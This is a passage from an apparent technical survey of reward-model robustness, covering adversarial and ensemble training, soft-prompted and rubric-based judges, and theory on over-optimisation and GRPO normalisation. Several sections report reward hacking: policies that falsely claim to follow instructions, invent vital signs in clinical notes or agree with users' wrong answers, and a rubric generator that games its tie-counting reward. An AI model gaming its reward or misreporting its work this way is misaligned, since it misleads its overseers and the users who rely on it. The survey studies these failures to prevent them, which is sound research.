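Another approach is to search for answers that the current reward model gets wrong and train on those. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training uses general rewordings, while REFORM, from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), looks for errors specific to one reward model. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on preferred answers to propose likely next words, and favours those that lower the reward model's score. To find bad answers with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours words that raise the score. It then trains the reward model further on a small set of these answers.

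Pathmanathan and Huang report that their method improved robustness by an average of 35% to 45% on two datasets about helpfulness and safety, with no loss of quality on familiar data. The method preserved the quality of the generated text under best-of-n sampling, PPO and DPO, rather than improving it.

The main weakness is the labelling. A valid example must "unambiguously belong to a known preference class", but the class is set by which policy wrote the answer, and no person checks it during the search. Steering a good policy towards low scores will sometimes produce bad answers that are still labelled as good.

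Wang, Zheng and colleagues proposed a related method, MetaRM, which uses the policy's new answers without labelling them. Before each ordinary training step, the reward model takes a trial step that widens the gaps between its scores for several new answers to the same prompt. It then computes the ranking loss on the original human pairs with the trial weights and uses the result to update its actual weights. This favours updates that fit the old data and also help to distinguish the new answers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that the policy kept improving over three to four rounds. The trial step widens the gaps whether or not the answers are in the right order, so the method relies on the old preferences still applying to the new text.

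### Several reward models instead of one

If the three reward models in an ensemble have independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation of the error by 42%. If half of the error variance is common to all three, averaging cuts it by only 18%. Models trained on the same pairs probably share many errors, such as scoring long answers too highly.

Yang and colleagues also tested an ensemble of three reward models, each trained from a different random starting point. With 400,000 pairs, averaging the three scores raised accuracy from 73.4% to 76.8% on HHH-Alignment, where GRM reached 79.8%, and from 71.2% to 73.7% on MT-Bench, slightly ahead of GRM. With 40,000 pairs, GRM was clearly better on both. Using the lowest score instead of the average reduced static accuracy but sometimes worked better in best-of-n sampling and PPO, because an answer then scores well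 only if all three models rate it highly. GRM's policies still did better, and GRM needs only one training run.

WARM, a 2024 method, averages the weights of several models, so scoring an answer takes no more computation than with one model. Developers still have to train every model in the average. Yang and colleagues mention the extra training but did not test WARM, so their results do not show how it compares with GRM.

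An ensemble can also be used to clean the training data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data and averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores for each pair. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average. GPT-4's judgements matched the human labels for 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest positive gaps, but for only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Reversing or softening the doubtful labels made PPO more stable and, in GPT-4's evaluation, made the policy's answers noticeably less harmful. But a label that conflicts with most models' scores can also reflect a real minority preference, which this procedure would erase.

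### Where the results can be compared

The two regularisation methods improved accuracy more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. With 400,000 pairs, GRM gained 1.1 points on its own dataset and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. BSR's gains were small and came only under shift. The goal-conditioned method gained more on familiar problems, so it looks more like a general improvement than a remedy for distribution shift in particular.

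The Skywork reward model's RM-Bench score is a rare point of comparison between studies. It was 70.1% overall in Hong and colleagues' test and 70.0% in Wang, Wu and colleagues'. BSR left the score unchanged, while the 8-billion-parameter probe model reached 73.0%. That higher score does not show that probes are the better method, because the probe model started from a newer language model and had extra preference data as well as the grades. Hong and colleagues mention GRM but compare BSR only with other versions of the ranking loss, so it remains unclear whether BSR or GRM works better on the same data, or whether their gains would add up.

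The effects on generated text are even harder to compare. Nath and colleagues could check their policy's answers against known solutions, whereas the contrastive, GRM and BSR experiments relied on GPT-4 or another reward model to judge outputs. Two of the teams also removed the KL penalty, while Hong and colleagues kept it. A method that prevents over-optimisation without the penalty might add little when the penalty already keeps the policy close to its starting point.

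## Tests of learned prompts on frozen models

Most of the methods above change a reward model's weights. Prompt tuning freezes the weights and learns only a few vectors. Its advocates argue that this should help with unfamiliar text, because a few vectors are less able to fit the quirks of a small dataset than billions of fine-tuned weights are. Most of the evidence for this argument comes from tasks other than reward modelling.

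### Early tests on questions and paraphrases

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced prompt tuning at Google in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on T5, a family of language models. On a standard set of language tasks, soft prompts did worse than fine-tuning on the smaller models but matched it at 11 billion parameters.

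The transfer test used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, for training and six other collections for testing, with no further training. The scores (F1, out of 100) measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Test collection | Source of the texts | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (familiar) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
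| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

The soft prompt did better than fine-tuning on four of the six unfamiliar collections, and its average score across all six was 2.0 points higher. TextbookQA accounts for all of that lead. On the other five, fine-tuning was ahead by an average of 0.1 points. Lester and colleagues observe that the soft prompt's gains were larger where the domain changed more, but fine-tuning won on the texts about films, which also differ quite a bit from encyclopaedia text.

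A second test used two collections of sentence pairs, in which the task is to decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. When both methods were trained on question pairs from Quora and tested on sentence pairs from the news, the soft prompt was 3.2 points more accurate than fine-tuning. When they were trained on the news pairs and tested on the Quora pairs, the two methods did about equally well.

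A learned prompt can transfer poorly even if it outperforms fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Concentrate Attention*, optimised prompts to classify reviews as positive or negative, then tested them on a different set of reviews. Accuracy fell by 8.49% on average, with losses ranging from 2.61% to 18.64% across prompts. The prompts that transferred best received more attention in the network's deep layers, and the amount varied less between inputs. Training soft prompts to have these properties raised accuracy in unfamiliar domains by 1.42%, a small gain compared with the average loss.

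Soft prompts also reduce the resources an ensemble needs, because several prompts can share one frozen model. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each task and took a majority vote, which raised the average score from 90.5 to 91.3. But prompts that use the same weights probably make many of the same errors, as reward models trained on the same pairs do.

### New images and new classes

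Image classifiers provide more detailed evidence. CoOp, the method behind CARP CoOp, learns a few vectors to put before a class name, in place of words such as "a photo of a", and leaves CLIP frozen. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 16 photographs for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. They then tested it on four altered collections with the same classes. These are the accuracies in per cent for the strongest of four versions of CLIP:

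| | ImageNet | Newly collected photos | Sketches | Deliberately hard photos | Paintings, cartoons and the like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 66.7 | 60.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 74.0 |
| New linear layer | 65.9 | 56.3 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| 16 learned vectors | 71.9 | 64.2 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 74.3 |
| 4 learned vectors | 71.7 | 64.6 | 47.9 | 49.9 | 75.1 |

A prompt of four learned vectors scored 5.0 points higher than the handwritten prompt on familiar images and 2.2 points higher on average on the altered ones. Across all four versions of CLIP, it beat the handwritten prompt in 15 of 16 comparisons on altered images, while a prompt of 16 vectors did so in 11. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shorter prompt overfits less.

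Freezing the weights is not enough to protect a model against shift. The linear layer also leaves CLIP frozen, yet it did much worse than the handwritten prompt on every altered collection, by 15.5 points on the last one. The linear layer has to learn each class from 16 photographs, whereas a learned prompt still uses CLIP's existing representation of the class's name. The frozen reward model in the GRM comparison, whose only trained part was a new head, resembles the linear layer more than it does a soft prompt.

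CoOp's weakness is with new classes. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that its prompt overfits the classes it was trained on and transfers poorly to other classes in the same dataset. On those, according to *CoPL* (2023), it does worse than CLIP with a handwritten prompt. The proposed repair, CoCoOp, adds a small network $h$ that adjusts every learned vector $v_m$ to the image $x$:

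$$v_m(x) = v_m + h(x)$$

CoCoOp generalised much better than CoOp to unseen classes, although *CoPL* reports that the handwritten prompt still beat CoCoOp on 7 of 11 datasets. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that replacing the information about the image with fixed random noise raised accuracy on both familiar and new classes. Adapting the prompt to each image is therefore unlikely to explain CoCoOp's improvement over CoOp.

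Altered images resemble response shift in a reward model, and unseen classes resemble a new criterion. On unseen classes, a learned prompt can do worse than a prompt written in plain words. CARP CoOp is more limited because it also learns a vector for each label, so it cannot score a new label until someone trains a vector for it.

### Soft prompts for a judge of shop chatbots

In November 2026, Janusko and colleagues tested soft prompts on LLM judges. Their dataset, FairBotBench, contains conversations between fictitious customers and online shops' chatbots. Three people graded each reply for bias, toxicity and personalisation from 1 to 5, with 5 the best on all three. The researchers trained on 9,615 replies and tested on another 1,941.

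They used four frozen models: Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model and each quality, they trained 32 vectors and placed them before a short written rubric. They measured agreement with the human grades by Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and a judge that systematically contradicts people gets a negative value.

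Agreement rose in all 12 combinations of model and quality. For the smallest Qwen model, it rose from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model overtook two of OpenAI's hosted models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. However, the hosted models were given only the short rubric and were not trained on the human grades.

The figure of 12 out of 12 is slightly optimistic because the researchers tried starting each soft prompt from both random vectors and the vectors of a written instruction, then reported whichever did better on the test set. Most of the gains held up when they repeated the training with three random seeds. The larger Qwen model's results barely changed, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was unstable on bias when its prompt started from random vectors.

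In a control test, adding 32 untrained random vectors sometimes improved a bad judge, but the results varied widely between draws, and trained vectors did better in nearly every case. Training therefore contributes to the gains, although part of the improvement on the worst judges may come from merely disturbing the input.

In the other control, the researchers removed the written rubric and trained the vectors to replace it. Agreement rose by 0.03 to 0.08 for the larger Qwen model, but for Llama 3.1 8B it fell on all three qualities, including from 0.752 to 0.583 on toxicity. So 32 vectors can replace the rubric for one model but not the other. Qwen's small gains may come from the way grades were collected, because in this control the program took the most probable of the five digits, whereas in the main runs the judge had to write a valid grade.

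### Learning the scale or learning the task

A judge that graded toxicity at random would score about 0, but some starting values are near −0.5. Under the short rubric, the judge has to "assess the toxicity" of a reply from 1 to 5, but 5 means "non-toxic". Llama 3.1 8B partly applied this scale backwards, and reversing its grades, without any training, raises its agreement from −0.539 to 0.391. The Qwen models instead gave nearly every reply a 1 or a 2 for bias and toxicity.

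A clearer text prompt fixes much of this. The longer guideline used by the human annotators defines 1 as the worst grade and 5 as the best, and asks whether the language is polite. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.644 on toxicity with this guideline and no soft prompt. The soft prompt averaged 0.752 over three seeds, so better wording alone gives about nine tenths of the soft prompt's improvement. Trained soft prompts beat the guideline throughout, but nobody tested the two together.

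Janusko and colleagues conclude that the soft prompts work largely by recalibrating the judge. The prompts change how the judge converts the features it detects in a reply into a grade, including the direction of the scale and the boundaries between grades. (Calibration more often refers to the match between confidence and accuracy.) They add that their experiments cannot distinguish recalibration from learning something new about the task.

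The usefulness of such a repair depends on how the grades are used. Correcting a reversed scale is essential if the grades will train a policy, because the policy would otherwise learn to be toxic. Moving the boundary between a 4 and a 5 matters to a company that reports average grades, but it changes the ranking of replies only by creating or breaking ties.

The shift test is harder to interpret for the same reason. The researchers took the toxicity prompts trained on shop dialogues and applied them to 940 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech and harmless text. These statements involve no customer, shop or surrounding conversation. Without soft prompts, three of the four judges had negative agreement. The soft prompts improved every model on every measure. The larger Qwen model reached the highest agreement, 0.619, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 0.410.

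This does show transfer to very different text. But the comparison is with the short rubric, which the models had already misread on the shop dialogues. A soft prompt that taught them only which end of the scale is good would help on ToxiGen too. Testing the longer guideline there would have shown how much more the soft prompt had learned. The best soft prompt on ToxiGen started from the written instruction, although random starts had worked slightly better for that model on the shop data, so choosing a prompt by its shop results would have missed it.

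The study does not compare soft prompts with LoRA, so it does not show whether a judge is more robust when every weight is frozen than when the weights change slightly. It measures distribution shift only for toxicity. It also does not test what happens when a policy is trained on these grades, and such a policy might well produce replies that the adapted judge overrates.

### Rubrics written from a contrast

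A learned prompt can also be ordinary text. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a rubric and leaves a second model, the judge, frozen. The training data come from a large teacher model, Qwen3 235B, which works through each pair of answers in three steps.

1. It examines each answer on the qualities that matter for the request, such as accuracy or format, and has to quote the passage that supports every finding.
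2. It compares the findings for the good answer with those for the bad one and writes a short rubric that accounts for the difference.
3. It judges the pair again using only that rubric. If it picks the wrong answer, the researchers discard the rubric.

An 8-billion-parameter model then learns to write such rubrics from 3,000 examples. In one test pair, a user asks for an executive summary of a company. One answer is a complete paragraph, and the other is a long list with headings that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge chose the list for being "comprehensive". With the generated rubric, which required a complete summary and no unrequested headings, the judge correctly chose the paragraph.

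The frozen 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.4% on three collections of preference pairs with no rubric. It reached 79.0% with rubrics from a generator whose teacher had skipped the first step, and 85.8% with the full method. Fine-tuning the judge as well added only 1.2 points. The method needs little data, since 1,000 examples gave 85.6% and 12,000 gave 86.0%. On the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, the frozen judge scored 81.1% and Skywork-Reward 8B scored 46.6%.

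Better instructions account for only part of these large gains. The generator reads both answers before it writes the rubric, so it can do much of the judging itself. For a geometry problem in the paper's appendix, one generated rule requires the answer to reach $r = 1 + \sqrt{2}$, which is the solution. The generator was also fine-tuned, so the system as a whole is not frozen. The test collections differ from the training data, but there is no test set similar to the training data for comparison, so the size of any loss from the shift is unknown.

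### Training the rubric writer by reinforcement learning

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object to deriving rubrics from contrasts. If both answers ignore the word limit, the word limit does not explain the preference and may never enter the rubric, yet a later answer could be judged on it. Their system, ReVeR, writes its rubric from the request alone and scores each answer separately. A rubric contains hard rules, which an answer either satisfies or breaks, and principles, which get a grade from 0 to 100. The judge can run a short program to count words or letters. The score is

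$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the answer satisfies and $\bar p$ is its average grade on the principles. An answer that satisfies three rules and averages 80 on the principles scores 3.79, while one that satisfies four rules and gets 0 on every principle scores 4. No amount of style can make up for a broken rule.

The generator and the judge, each with 4 billion parameters, first learned by imitating a larger model. This raised average accuracy on 11 sets of preference pairs from 57.0% to 68.1%. The researchers then trained the generator by reinforcement learning with the judge fixed. The generator wrote a rubric for each request, and the judge used it to score two answers. The generator received a reward of 1 if the answer people preferred scored higher and no reward for a tie.

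Average accuracy rose by 1.0 point, with gains on seven sets and losses on four. When the judge scored every answer five times and averaged the scores, the advantage shrank to 0.3 points. The rubrics also overlapped less with those that human experts had written for the same requests. The overlap, measured by F1, fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat requests and from 46.3 to 38.1 on requests with detailed instructions.

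The rubric generator learned to write fewer hard rules and more principles because of the way its reward counts ties. Two answers often satisfy the same rules and tie, whereas grades on a principle nearly always differ. The generator dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities, such as accuracy. Ties on the detailed requests fell from 4.1% to 1.4%, but the judge was less accurate on pairs that principles decided. The generator was exploiting its own reward, which is a mild form of over-optimisation.

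Liu and Wang also trained policies on the scores. The additional reinforcement learning made little difference to these policies: their average across several tests was 0.5 points lower with DPO and 0.8 points higher with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt. Rubric-ARM, the most accurate of the earlier rubric-based models in the comparison, did worse. Its judge can only read an answer's claim to have followed instructions, whereas ReVeR's can check the claim by counting. A policy trained with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's verdicts learned to make such claims. They appeared in 56 of its 541 answers to requests with checkable instructions, compared with 1 before training, while the share of requests whose instructions were all met fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

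### Reward models that learn from examples in the prompt

A reward model can also take its scoring standard from a few comparisons placed in its input. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a 4-billion-parameter model to do this. Each training example contains 1 to 16 comparisons followed by a new pair to score. Training updates all the weights. They then stay fixed, and a user changes the standard by changing the comparisons.

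The model gives each answer two numbers, a score $u$ and a confidence $s$. The scores give the usual Bradley–Terry probability $\mu = \sigma(u_w - u_l)$, and the confidences determine how firmly the model holds to it. The loss favours the answer that people chose but adds a penalty for moving far from complete uncertainty. The penalty has weight $\lambda / N$, so it weakens as the number of comparisons $N$ grows. Hong, Tang and Wang prove that the loss for a pair is then lowest at

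$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and one comparison, the probability the model assigns to the preferred response stops rising at 0.92, a gap of 2.4 between the two scores. With 16 comparisons it stops at 0.994, a gap of 5.1. The ordinary ranking loss has no such stopping point. The stopping point limits only the model's confidence on its training pairs. The model's scores for a policy's text can still be wrong by any amount, so this is not the guarantee against over-optimisation that the researchers present it as.

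On RM-Bench, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example comparison to 70.8% with 64, all drawn from the same part of the benchmark as the test pair. An ordinary reward model trained on similar data scored 70.2% with no examples. The new model therefore needs dozens of relevant examples to match an ordinary one when responses are judged by the usual standard.

Unlike a fixed reward model, the model can adapt when the standard changes. When the researchers reversed the labels in the examples so that the more harmful or dishonest answer won, the model followed the reversed standard in up to 89% of test pairs. This is also a risk, since whoever supplies the examples can make the model reward harm.

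They also tested partial changes by reversing a fraction of the examples about safety and then asking about moral dilemmas. In their view, a model shown 30% reversed examples should ideally follow the reversed preference on 30% of the new pairs. With 64 examples, the model missed this target by 7.6 percentage points on average. The target is reasonable if the reversed labels reflect a real minority, but if they are mistakes, the model should follow the majority every time.

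Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that in-context preference learning can fail for people unlike those in the training data. They study a simplified transformer that averages the differences between chosen and rejected answers over the examples, then applies one fixed linear correction. Suppose a person gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, and two answers always differ by one unit on both. This person almost always picks the more accurate answer, so the choices contain little information about brevity, and the ratio of the averages is about 23 to 1. For someone with weights of 1 and 0.25, who has the same relative priorities but weaker preferences, the ratio is 4.7 to 1. No single linear correction can recover the true weights for everyone.

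Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from yes-or-no choices as fundamentally impossible, but the proof shows this only for a simplified network. With enough varied comparisons, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to the new person's choices would recover the weights.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since a quick choice suggests a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, dividing the average choice (counted as +1 or −1) by the average response time gives twice the difference between the scores. In simulations with GPT-2, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 69.4% to 87.5%, while accuracy for familiar ones fell from 92.5% to 90.5%. In data from 42 people choosing between snacks, with 16 examples each, accuracy for people outside the training set rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. Response times would be harder to use when people choose between two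 long answers, because they also depend on how much there is to read.

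## Mathematical results: accuracy, strength of signal and the size of a prompt

A reward model can rank almost every pair of answers correctly and still lead a policy to the worst answer. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, and the reward model gives its highest score to the worst one but ranks the other 999 correctly. It misranks only the 999 of 499,500 pairs that include the worst answer, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. But choosing the highest-scoring answer from all 1,000 always returns the worst one, and choosing it from a random draw of 100 different answers returns the worst one 10% of the time.

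In reinforcement learning, the damage depends on the strength of the KL penalty, $\tau$. Suppose the 999 good answers have a true quality and a score close to 1, while the worst has a true quality of 0 and a score of 2. If the starting model gives every answer the same probability, the best policy under the penalised objective produces the worst answer 0.3% of the time when $\tau = 1$ and 96% of the time when $\tau = 0.1$. The reward model's static accuracy is the same in both cases.

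### Average error and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how far this problem can go in best-of-n sampling. They measure the reward model's error on answers from the starting model:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

Here $r^*$ is the true quality, which lies between 0 and a maximum $R$. The regret is the amount by which the average quality of the chosen answers falls short of that of a good comparison policy $\pi^*$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

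$$\frac{R\,C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is large when the starting model rarely writes the comparison policy's answers. If the comparison policy always gives the same answer and the starting model writes that answer 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer.

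The second term grows with $n$ because best-of-n can make an answer up to $n$ times as probable, so a rare error can count up to $n$ times as much. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this limit into the factor $\sqrt{n}$. In the example above, the average error is 0.002 points per answer, but $\varepsilon$ is 0.063, and with $n = 100$ the second term is 0.63. The actual loss of quality is about 0.1, so the bound is loose here. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$.

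The theorem describes worst cases and does not show how common they are. A reward model whose errors all fall on low-scoring answers would not cause this harm. Still, a small average error on the starting model's answers does not guarantee that a reward model will avoid it.

Huang and colleagues propose a different penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. It multiplies an answer's original probability by $(r - \lambda)/\beta$, or by zero if that is negative, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier rises linearly with the score, whereas under the KL penalty it rises exponentially. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in the example writes the worst answer 1.1% of the time. This figure is not quite comparable with the 96% above, because the two penalties are on different scales, and the new one also limits how often the policy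 writes a rare answer that deserves its high score. The advantage of the new penalty is that, for a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows.

In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the guarantee for a policy that takes the top score depends on how well the data cover every policy that might result. The guarantee for a pessimistic policy, which discounts uncertain scores, requires good coverage only of the optimal policy.

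### Which answers to label

The same reasoning can guide the collection of human labels. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a developer who can pay experts to label a few answers and correct the reward model before training. If the labelled answers come from a distribution $\rho$, the regret (now counting the KL penalty) is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\; C_{\max}\; \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(r^* - r)$$

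where $C_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the policies of interest make any answer more probable than $\rho$ does. The proof moves gradually from the learned reward to the true one. At each step, the loss depends on how much the errors vary under the current policy, and $C_{\max}$ converts that into their variance on the labelled answers. An error that is the same for every answer has no variance and does no harm, which fits the arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores.

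Labelling the starting model's typical answers keeps the measured variance low, but $C_{\max}$ is still very large if training later favours a rare kind of answer. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore sample from an "envelope", which gives more weight to any answer that some plausible reward would make common. They derive it by assuming that the true reward and the corrected one are both close to the current judge, an assumption that developers usually cannot check.

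In one test, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising the model against this judge raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's typical answers left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all those answers were already right. Using 256 labels from the envelope instead reduced it to 2.1%. The test allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimised policy exactly, so it isolates the effect of the choice of labels but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

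A second test did train a policy to write clinical notes. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, and some notes contained invented ones. After the researchers revised the judge's rubric using eight typical notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they revised it using eight notes from the envelope instead, the share ended at 1.0%. Another language model, not a doctor, supplied the reference labels.

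### A perfect ranking with a weak signal

Reinforcement learning can also fail because the scores of the policy's answers are too close together. Consider a policy that chooses among three answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Both rank the answers correctly. If each answer has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, the gradient of the average reward is

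$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. For the best answer, the gradient is 0.33 with the first reward model and 0.0033 with the second. A step of size 1 raises that answer's probability from 33.3% to 44.8% in the first case and to 33.4% in the second.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended this argument to language models. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. If $V$ is its average over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

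$$V^{-1/3}$$

This holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. A small $V$ makes the initial gradient small, and the main part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

A second theorem, for policies with a separate number for each answer, shows that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while one that is almost entirely wrong can improve it quickly. This fast improvement is possible if the inaccurate reward model scores one good answer far above the rest and the starting policy sometimes writes that answer. With 1,000 answers, such a reward model's accuracy can be as low as 0.2%.

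Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates a weak policy's good and bad answers may give nearly equal scores to everything a stronger policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. CARP gave most stories middling scores, which is a plausible example of low reward variance.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the reference evaluator and trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters with RLOO. They made a perfectly accurate but weak reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts. It improved the policy much more slowly than trained reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Across the six reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on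 the policy's answers, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These correlations come from only six models, one of which the researchers built to demonstrate the effect.

A reward model with high variance is not necessarily a good one. In a comparison of published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not improve as much. Variance also doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, where a perfect ranking is always optimal.

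### How far normalisation helps

If a reward model's scores are all on a small scale, multiplying them by a constant solves the problem. Razin and colleagues had already put every reward model on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by a single standard deviation, computed across prompts. Rescaling cannot help when the scores are flat on some prompts and varied on others, as with their weakened version of ArmoRM.

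GRPO instead normalises separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers with scores $r_1, \ldots, r_G$ and trains on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The two reward models in the three-answer example then give identical values, 1, 0 and −1. GRPO would likewise undo the division by 1,000 almost exactly, so that experiment probably overstates the problem for developers who use GRPO. (Razin and colleagues did repeat a different experiment with GRPO, the one that pairs published reward models with several starting policies.) *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a similar cancellation for agents: when every attempt in a group fails, the size of a small added reward drops out, and the reward acts at full strength.

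The cancellation also magnifies errors. Suppose the true differences between three answers are 0.01, as before, but the scores carry independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Only about 4% of the variance in the scores reflects quality. Normalisation still scales the scores up to the usual spread, so the policy learns mainly from the errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate, and the bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

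*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of dividing by $\sigma$. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, omitting the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics problems, where a program gives each answer an exact 0 or 1, omitting it made little difference. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge (2026) interprets the division as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt, and found that it helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the newer algorithm Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO changes which groups count.

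Rescaling scores cannot recover a difference that is absent from the sample. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out that normalised values carry no useful information when all the scores in a group are equal. The same happens in most groups when the only answer that would score differently is rare. If the policy writes that answer once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain it.

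### How fine-tuning can distort good features

The theorem that motivated GRM shows how fine-tuning can damage a pretrained model's features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved it in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They study a network with two linear layers, in which a matrix $B$ turns the input into features and a head $v$ turns the features into a prediction.

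An example with two inputs shows the mechanism. The correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ already equals it because $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The head multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at 0 and should be 1. Every training example has $x_2 = 0$. If training changes only the head, $v$ rises to 1 and the network gives the correct output for every input.

Full fine-tuning also changes $b_1$, but it never changes $b_2$, because $x_2$ is always zero in training. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when $v b_1 = 1$, at $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$. The network then predicts the training data perfectly, but for the unfamiliar input $(0, 1)$ it predicts 0.79 instead of 1, because the head has adapted to a feature that changed in only one direction.

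The general proof uses the same link between head and features. The head would have to come close to its ideal value to predict correctly on unfamiliar directions, where the features have not changed. But by then the features for familiar inputs would have changed too much for the model to fit the training data. The error of fine-tuning under shift therefore stays above a minimum throughout training, so stopping early does not remove it. The theorem requires good pretrained features, an initial head far from its ideal value, and test data that go beyond the directions seen in training.

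Kumar and colleagues found the predicted pattern in image classifiers, on average over ten shifts:

| What training changes | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets designed to resemble the training data closely.

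These results support changing few weights, but only up to a point, since the best method in the table changes every weight. It works better because the head is already good when the features start to change, so they change much less. For an ordinary reward model with a randomly initialized head, this suggests training the head alone first. A generative judge has no new head, so prompt tuning avoids this source of distortion, but careful fine-tuning of the same judge would too. The theorem concerns squared error in a linear network and does not cover soft prompts, which can also alter the features of unfamiliar texts.

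### How long a prompt can be

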